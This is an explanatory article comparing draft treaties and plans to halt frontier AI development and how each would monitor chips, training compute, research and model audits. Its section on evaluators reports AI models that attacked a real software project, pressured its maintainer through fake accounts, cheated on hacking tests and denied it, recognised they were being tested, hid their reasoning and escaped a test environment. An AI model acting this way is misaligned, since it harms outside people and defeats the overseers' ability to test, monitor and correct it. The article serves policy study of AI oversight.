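# Monitoring provisions in published draft treaties to halt frontier AI development

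## What a treaty to halt AI development would have to monitor

A treaty to halt frontier AI development would bind states to stop building AI systems above a stated limit, either for a fixed period or until they agree that it is safe to continue. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts and plans since 2023. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many of them fear that ASI would escape human control and could cause human extinction. Each text combines a ban, a cap or a power to order a pause with a way to check that companies, laboratories and governments comply. The checks range from reports by large data centres to interviews with individual scientists.

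A treaty would need monitoring because the states concerned distrust each other. A government that stops while a rival continues in secret gives up commercial and military advantages, and it gains no safety if the rival's system turns out to be the dangerous one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The paper, which contains the most detailed of the drafts, was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence.

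Each government would therefore want evidence it could trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Detection exposes secret work, but it cannot by itself stop a state that breaks the rules openly. Arms-control specialists use the term "breakout" for a rush to build the forbidden system before others can react. Monitoring can at best give early warning of a breakout.

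### Training, inference and compute thresholds

Developers make an AI model by training it. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Using a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both run on specialised chips. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

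The number and speed of a developer's chips limit how quickly it can complete a training run. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. Analysts measure stocks of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, so a stock with the combined speed of 100 H100s counts as 100 H100-equivalents. Suppose a laboratory owns 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them about two years. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at full speed could finish it in a little over a day. In practice both would take longer, because chips seldom reach full speed during training.

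Most of the proposals rely on this arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a duty or a ban applies, and a compute cap is a threshold that nobody may cross. The MIRI draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and forbids anyone to hold more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so a forbidden run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be worth attempting. For comparison, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that level by 2025.

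Computation is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a training threshold as a first filter, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Critics respond that this tendency has been observed but is not guaranteed to continue. Researchers also disagree about which computation to count. Some would count only the first, large-scale phase of training, while others would add later refinement of the model (post-training) and even inference. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a millionfold difference.

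### Chips, their use, and research

A treaty built on such thresholds can monitor the stock of AI chips, what the chips are used for, and research that reduces the computing power needed for training.

Chips are the easiest thing to monitor because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. An inspectorate could count new chips as they leave the factory, but it would have to find the chips already in circulation. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat new chips, existing chips and chips already under monitoring as separate problems. They judge the search for hidden chips the most likely to fail. Satellites can identify a site of about 10,000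 H100-equivalents by its cooling plant, but a site a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a mid-size office building from above. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

A treaty would have to monitor how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same machines can serve customers with an existing model or train a new one. Methods for telling these activities apart are called chip-use verification. They require some kind of access: inspectors in the building, tamper-proof cameras, meters on the power and network cables, or a rerun of work that the operator has declared. Engineers are also designing hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or fitted to a chip that report, limit or disable its use. Much of this technology is immature. Scher and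 Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often compensate for this, but an inspector who can recognise a forbidden training run may also learn a company's secrets. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

The MIRI draft focuses on preventing new training, on the assumption that existing models are safe enough to keep running. If developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, or could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues concede would take more invasive measures.

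Research is the hardest activity to monitor, because a better training method can begin as an idea and a small experiment. Yet such methods can greatly weaken a compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that would take the laboratory with 16 H100s two years to train would take eight months a year later, and less than three months the year after that. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

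A regime that monitored only chips would have to keep lowering its limits until they covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose instead to restrict the research itself and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work directed at the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Few other proposals would monitor researchers this way. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include tracking where researchers work, and both come from MIRI.

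### Tools from arms control

Most of the proposed checks have precedents in arms control, especially nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than 50 years of international nuclear monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, it finds only two major agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since lapsed. Five tools recur.

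| Tool | How it works | Use in nuclear and chemical treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A state reports what it holds and where. | States without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); members of the chemical convention report weapons and relevant plants. |
| Register | A standing record follows each item until it leaves service. | START I, the US-Soviet missile treaty of 1991, included a shared database of missiles and launchers; chemical inspectors keep inventories of declared weapons. |
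| Routine inspection | Inspectors or instruments check a declared site, on a schedule or continuously. | The IAEA combines visits with cameras and sensors that run around the clock; chemical inspectors visit declared plants. |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go at short notice to a site suspected of an undeclared violation. | Any member of the chemical convention can request one on another member's territory; the IAEA's nearest counterpart is the special inspection. |
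| National technical means | A state uses its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. | The US-Soviet missile treaties relied on them and forbade interference; the chemical convention relies mainly on inspectors. |

These tools differ in how much consent they need. National technical means need none. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), they can reveal large AI sites and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments, but they are poor at detecting violations that involve only software. On-site inspection gives firmer assurance, but states have to agree to it first, so a government needs a rival's permission to learn what the rival's chips are doing.

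The nuclear precedent fits AI imperfectly because chips, unlike missiles, can switch from permitted to forbidden work between inspections. The MIRI draft also requires more of verification than the nuclear treaties did, because it is meant to prevent a new technology rather than contain existing weapons, and because MIRI considers a single failure intolerable. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the nuclear system was itself built through separate treaties, which created the IAEA, the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the limits on American and Soviet arsenals.

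### The texts and their standing

Two of the texts compared use treaty language. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the first, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), has fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI's technical governance team posted it on 18 November 2025, and Scher and colleagues (2026) republished it in conference proceedings the following July.

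*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a policy plan. Another policy plan, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes building much of the control into the hardware. The research paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, takes a similar approach.

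The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is an academic recommendation that Scholefield and colleagues made in March 2025 after reviewing earlier proposals. Unlike the others, it would not stop development outright. Above a compute threshold, a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would audit developers and could order a pause.

All of these come from a small group of researchers and advocates. Wasil worked on both the 2023 treaty and the study of verification methods, Scher on both the MIRI draft and the catalogue of mechanisms, and Otto Barten on both the conditional treaty and *How to Catch a GPU*. Much of the technical assessment therefore comes from people who also have their own proposals. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the existing plans pay too little attention to finding hidden chips and keeping track of new ones.

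No government is known to have formally proposed any of these texts, or a halt treaty of its own. The nearest official step came in September 2026, when 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not propose a halt, and neither the United States nor China signed. That same week, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Singapore's prime minister signed, but days later the country's foreign minister told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" and suggested considering a framework convention on safeguards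 instead (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

The U.S. and China have at least begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports plans for a first meeting by November. "Super intelligence" does not mean ASI here, because the White House uses the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). In November the two presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

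Other official texts from the autumn are further from a treaty to halt AI development. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which covers model evaluation, incident reporting and the ability to shut models down. US lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban ASI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but a national law would give other states no right to inspect.

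### Five questions about intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is a matter of how many actors a regime reaches, how much it sees of their work, and what it can make them do. These can come apart. A low compute threshold with a light reporting duty touches many laboratories and learns little about each, while a high threshold with resident inspectors touches a few companies and sees nearly everything they do. Five questions keep the differences visible:

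1. Who is covered? The answer may be a few operators of very large data centres, every owner of a rack of AI chips, or individual researchers.
2. What goes on the register? Some regimes would record only chips and their locations. Others would add training runs, or people and their employers.
3. What may inspectors see? A power meter reveals far less than the training code, the data or the finished model.
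4. What may the body order? It might only request information, or it might have the power to stop a training run or close a site.
5. What limits it? Possible limits include a state's veto, confidentiality rules, a right of appeal, and an end date for the powers themselves.

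## The conditional treaty: a pause ordered by AI safety institutes

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers continue under audit until public evaluators judged a training run too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the idea in Time in November 2024. Four months later, Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, turned it into a list of provisions.

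The Observatory wanted governments to agree on the rules for a pause in advance and apply them only when needed. The campaign group PauseAI was already calling for a global pause, but many people thought this unrealistic while AI with human-like abilities might still be a long way off and existing systems were useful. However, a breakthrough comparable to the transformer might produce such AI after only a few months' training, leaving no time to negotiate. The proposal built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended in 2024, which take effect if testers find a specified dangerous capability in a model.

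A conditional treaty has advantages over an immediate halt. A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, since development would stop only if evidence of danger emerged. The treaty would not cover specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery. The institutes could tighten or relax the rules as testing improved, without new negotiations. Once the leading powers had signed, each would also have an interest in checking that the others complied.

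The article covered loss of human control over AI, and the paper adds other malfunctions and malicious use. The article proposed halting all potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries once AI came too close to loss of control, whereas the paper proposes pausing individual models. Both leave out slower social harms such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality, which the Existential Risk Observatory says it may take up later.

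### From threshold to pause

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the compute threshold. The institutes would set the threshold, decide which computation counts toward it and revise it over time. They could also add other criteria.

The threshold they chose would determine how many developers the treaty reached. One H100 at full speed performs 10²¹ FLOP in about 12 days, while performing 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take 10,000 of them. Earlier proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ FLOP in the 2023 compute cap treaty to 10²⁵ in PauseAI's plan. Domestic rules have started at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from 10²⁶.

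Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit.

| Audit | What auditors examine | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities and behaviour, using standard tests (evaluations) and deliberate attempts to provoke harm (red-teaming) | AI safety institutes or other public bodies, at intervals during development that the institutes approve |
| Information security | Protection of the source code, training data and finished model against theft | Accredited private firms |
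| Governance | Risk management procedures, and whether staff put safety first | Accredited private firms |

The model audits are the most intrusive. Public auditors would send the model requests and read its answers, as ordinary users do, but would also look inside it. With the fullest access, they would read its weights (the trained parameters), trace its internal signals as it runs, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The governance audits would cover staff as well as documents. Scholefield and colleagues cite the precedent of nuclear plants, where IAEA inspectors interview employees about their attitudes to safety. The institutes could also ask a developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a set level.

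The paper contains two versions of the rule for pausing. In one, a developer must convince the institutes that its model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the other, states must pause development if the institutes determine that a model poses such a risk. The two versions lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but when tests are inconclusive, the first implies a pause and the second lets training continue.

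The paper's review shows that earlier writers disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger, and he wants tests strong enough to persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this fully.

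"Unacceptable" has no definition either. The article in Time suggested, as an example, a loss-of-control risk below 0.002% a year, which it described as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than a 0.01% yearly chance of core damage, but adopt neither figure. Meeting any such threshold would be very hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that a failure rate was no higher than 0.002%, or one in 50,000, an auditor would need about 150,000 independent trials that were representative of real use and produced no failures.

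Once the institutes ordered a pause, national governments would have to enforce it. The pause would ideally bind public and private developers, including military ones. Unlike several earlier plans, this one has no exemption that would let a single international laboratory continue above the limit. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how many institutes must agree, whether a developer can appeal or keep using the paused model internally, or what evidence would end the pause.

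### Checking compliance between states

An institute can audit only the models it knows about. Scholefield and colleagues propose that states find the others by monitoring the supply of computing hardware. Chip sellers and buyers would report their transactions, and cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much computation each one used. Governments would also use customs and financial data, satellite images and records of energy use. Inspectors would carry out routine and challenge inspections.

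The paper ranks these methods by feasibility. Customs and financial intelligence come first, then remote sensing, then inspections. Hardware-enabled mechanisms come last, partly because operators might have to refit or replace existing chips.

The most feasible methods reveal the least about whether a company has paused. Customs records can show that a company bought 50,000 chips, but not that it has stopped training a particular model on them. Other states would need inspectors on site to confirm that, or methods for verifying chip use, which the paper leaves to future research.

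Institutes may get deep access only to models developed in their own jurisdiction, so they would probably also have to recognise one another's audits. The United States, for example, would have to rely on a Chinese institute's audit of a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out site inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they do not propose one for the model audits, where suspicion is likely to be just as strong.

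Their review finds that earlier proposals broadly agree on monitoring compute but disagree about who should do it. PauseAI, Tolga Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil would each create a new international organisation. Robert Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify states instead of companies, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Other researchers think neither treaties nor new institutions are feasible soon and would instead build on existing bodies such as the UN and the G7.

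### Can evaluators recognise danger in time?

The treaty works only if evaluators find dangers before they cause harm. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues described evaluation as an immature science and quoted a warning from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that tests could not certify a system as safe. Evaluators have since caught serious misbehaviour, but their work in 2026 also shows that a clean result is weak evidence that a system is safe.

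In July 2026 UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though no harm resulted.

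To see how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none.

The newer Anthropic models look far safer on these figures, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at recognising a test. An institute deciding on a pause would face the same uncertainty whenever a model passed a test.

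Questioning the models did not reliably show how they would act or had acted. The researchers replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when they let it continue the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in separate UK AISI tests, all five models cheated on hacking tasks and most did not admit it when asked.

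Bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. But a developer could dispute such evidence, especially for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning described the results of its own actions as fabricated in 89% of runs.

Evaluators rely heavily on this written reasoning, and it may become less useful. On 2 December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Astra, which is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes.

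Reviews of a whole company's safety evidence have similar limits. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

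Timing is a further difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. This may be one reason for the doubt about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

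Some of the most reassuring evidence also becomes available only after release. In May, METR (2026) accepted that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, carried a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. METR relied on later evidence, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor deciding whether a half-finished training run may continue would not have this post-release evidence.

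The treaty would remedy some of these weaknesses. METR's reviewers worked on terms they had agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions to it. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Public auditors under a treaty would have a legal basis for seeing such material, although publishing it would remain contentious.

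Audits during development would also cover models before their developers use them internally. This matters because such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", as the policy researcher Alan Chan told reporters. Gioino (2026) also reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, after its agents escaped from a test environment. A developer can evidently stop a run at short notice, but an incident prompted this pause rather than a scheduled audit.

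### What the institutes may do now

The institutes do not yet have the authority they would need under the treaty. UK AISI has done much of the testing described above, but it is not a regulator. On the page where it published the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. Even its inquiry into its own incident depended on an agreement with Anthropic about who could read the unredacted records.

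UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking turned off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out more unauthorised attacks than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model anyway. The safeguards may well have made the public version safer than the tested one, but the company made the decision to release it. Under the treaty, the institutes would have had to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

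Elsewhere, AI safety institutes vary in status and powers. The article in Time counted China among the countries that had one. Four months later, Scholefield and colleagues wrote that China had no official national institute, but had five institutions that together did similar work. Since they consider Chinese membership essential, China would have to choose or create a body that others would trust. In the United States, the national institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 under agreements with the companies. The EU has gone further towards regulation, and its AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise the compute threshold for stricter duties.

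METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside testers assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot is a useful precedent for the audits, but these companies took part voluntarily, and a company facing a possible pause would have much more reason to resist.

### The proponents' answer

The treaty's proponents conceded in their article that it would remain difficult to say how close to loss of control is too close, but argued that somebody has to answer the question and that public institutes are better placed to do so than the developers. They never claimed that evaluations could certify safety, and the paper adds security and governance audits so that a decision need not rest on model tests alone. It also recommends incident reporting, partly because people may support strong measures only after seeing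 concrete harm.

Their best reply is the stricter version of the pausing rule, which requires the developer to convince the institutes, so weak tests count against continuing. Some developers have moved in this direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

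But the stricter rule would remove much of the treaty's political appeal. If the institutes had applied it in late 2026, they could hardly have accepted evidence that METR considered far from adequate, and they might have had to pause leading models almost at once. Governments that signed because the treaty required little of them would face the halt they wanted to avoid. The looser rule would keep the treaty's appeal, but the institutes would have to prove danger with tests that the newest models increasingly recognise. MIRI's staff would not wait for such proof. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for halting first, to gain time to learn how to build AI safely.

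## Compute caps and licences: the 2023 treaty draft and A Narrow Path

Under a fixed limit on computation, inspectors would have to establish how large a training run was, but not how dangerous the finished model might be, which is the hardest judgement public evaluators would have to make under the conditional treaty. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, has promoted versions of this idea since 2023. In every version, each government regulates the developers and data centres on its own territory, and other states or an international body check that it does.

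### The two thresholds of the 2023 treaty

Miotti and Akash Wasil put the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drawing on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The draft sorts AI systems by the computation used to develop them. Above a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, each state would prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for both military and civilian purposes. Between that limit and a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, anyone who developed or used a system would have to show that they followed appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

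The ban covers possession and use as well as new training. GPT-4 took more than ten times the permitted computation, and the draft has no exception for existing models, so signatories would have to withdraw it and every model of similar size. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets existing models keep running. In *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same period, Miotti and Wasil (2023) put the limit at around the size of ChatGPT and expected the vast majority of AI development to stay far below it.

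The Danger Threshold is a thousand times lower, and a single H100 could reach it. The treaty also applies more broadly than the policy paper, which requires evidence of safety only from developers. Under the treaty, a hospital that ran a modest language model on its own server could have to show its safeguards too.

The standard of proof determines how much the middle band would permit. In the paper, developers must convince regulators that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. Possible evidence includes an explanation of how the system reaches its conclusions, a convincing case that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and proof that bypassing its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts do not yet know how to show safety in this way, so a regulator who applied the standard strictly would have to refuse nearly everyone.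 The moratorium would then in effect begin at 10²¹ FLOP.

Two definitions in the draft would cause trouble for inspectors. It defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers usually train large models with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. A company could argue that those operations do not count, so a final text would need a conversion rule. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of computation. It defines this as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but names no test and no body to apply one. Miotti and Wasil wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and that existing systems matched or exceeded people on some challenging cognitive tasks, so governments could have disputed from the first day whether products on sale were illegal.

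The drafters expected both thresholds to fall as training methods improved. At the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2023 would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²² by late 2026 to block the same capabilities. A laboratory with 16 H100s at full speed could finish a run of that size in about a month. At that rate of improvement, the Moratorium Threshold would reach the original Danger Threshold in a little more than six years. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and an international agency would later take over adjusting them. The draft has no voting rule for the period before the agency exists, so a state with a large AI industry might be able to stall a reduction.

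### What the treaty fixes and what it leaves to negotiation

The prohibitions have numbers attached to them, whereas most of the monitoring is a promise to negotiate.

| Subject | Duty in the 2023 draft | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | States report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. | How large a concentration must be |
| Inspection | States negotiate in good faith on a protocol for independent evaluators. | What evaluators may see, how much notice they give, whether a state may refuse |
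| International agency | States negotiate to create a body that would verify compliance, adjust the thresholds and study powerful AI. | Deadline, budget, voting |
| Suspected violations | States investigate credible threats and report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council. | Penalties |
| Emergencies | States build and regularly test a plan to stop a training run or withdraw a model. | How quickly the plan must work |
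| Informants | States protect whistleblowers and set up a hotline between leaders. | The form of protection |

Governments would therefore report on themselves at first. The draft states that reporting must allow outsiders to verify declared sites and detect secret ones, but it provides no inspectors to do either. Its hardware definition is also very broad, covering any chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. A chip a tenth as fast as an H100 could reach that level in about four months. The meaning of "large concentrations" would almost entirely determine whether the register listed a few hundred data centres or millions of machines.

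Enforcement would be weak against the strongest states. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, both have a veto in the Security Council. The parties would handle disputes over the treaty through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The treaty could enter into force between only two states, and either could leave on six months' notice.

The treaty would also require civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected violations, including by their competitors. Whistleblowers could report to their own government or to a trusted international agency. Once it exists, the agency would give employees some protection if their own government is behind the violation.

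The emergency article is more concrete, and *Taking control* explains how it might work. A government would register all AI development above a set amount of computation, keep a direct line to the companies, and employ a small team to watch for danger. It would also hold a drill every few months, for example by contacting OpenAI and having ChatGPT withdrawn for a few minutes. Such a drill would show whether the government could stop a model, though it would reveal little about the company's technology.

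Events in 2026 suggest that a determined government can get AI models shut down. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. It helped that the company cooperated and ran the models on servers it could switch off. Such an order would do little about a model whose weights were already on thousands of private machines.

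### The dispute over an exempt laboratory

Unlike the treaty text, *Taking control* makes an exception to the cap. Only a joint international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models above the Moratorium Threshold. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across many tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed the laboratory in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* as the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI.

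The proposal relies first on cloud companies to monitor training runs. Member states would order them to block any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That is true for a customer who rents everything from one provider, but a developer could split its work among several, and a company or army with its own data centre has no provider to block it. For the longer term, the proposal adds a directory of AI chips, together with export controls on chips, their designs and the equipment to make them.

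Supporters of the exemption see it as the way to end the halt. Research on controlling powerful AI could continue without commercial pressure, and governments would have a reason to join because members would share the benefits. MAGIC would begin by building models that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones. It would then expand their abilities slowly, stopping at any stage where it could not prove they were safe.

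Opponents reply that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build such systems safely, and that an escaped system would be just as dangerous if an international body had built it. They also see no level at which a cap with an exception for MAGIC would make sense, since states would want to exceed it for their own critical projects if doing so were harmless, and MAGIC should not exceed it if doing so were dangerous. A ban without exceptions would also be easier to defend in public, because no government would have to explain why a favoured group may take a risk forbidden to everyone else.

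The answer to this objection depends on whether MAGIC could tell when to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence yet supports the safer designs they have in mind. They also warn that the laboratory's discoveries could be dangerous outside it. For example, a leaked method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would make the largest existing models much more powerful.

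MAGIC's proposed secrecy would complicate monitoring. It would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into separate groups. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", face prison for disclosing secrets, and accept limits on similar work after they left. The laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A state bound by the moratorium could therefore have no access to the most advanced work and have to trust that the laboratory was not serving a rival.

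The 2023 treaty does not settle the dispute. It never mentions MAGIC, and it requires states to prohibit all systems above the threshold. However, its proposed agency would study highly powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and ASI safely. The treaty does not specify whether the agency could train such systems itself to obtain that evidence.

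### A Narrow Path: four prohibitions

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan with three phases. Phase 0 would use national laws and institutions, backed by a treaty, to prevent anyone from building ASI for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In Phase 2, scientists would develop powerful AI that remains under human control.

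On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the 20 years a "forcing function", because planners with a definite number have to check whether their measures would hold for that long. He said the period also allows for how slowly governments act, and that he knew people who thought it too short. Narrower AI, he said, would keep developing and transforming work and education in the meantime.

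Computation has a smaller role here than in the 2023 treaty. Miotti still considered it the best available proxy for a model's power, but he pointed out that better algorithms raise performance without adding to it. OpenAI's newest model at the time also gained much of its ability from extra computation during inference, which a limit on training does not capture. The plan therefore prohibits certain kinds of system directly:

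- **Superintelligent AI.** Nobody may build AI that surpasses humans across general tasks.
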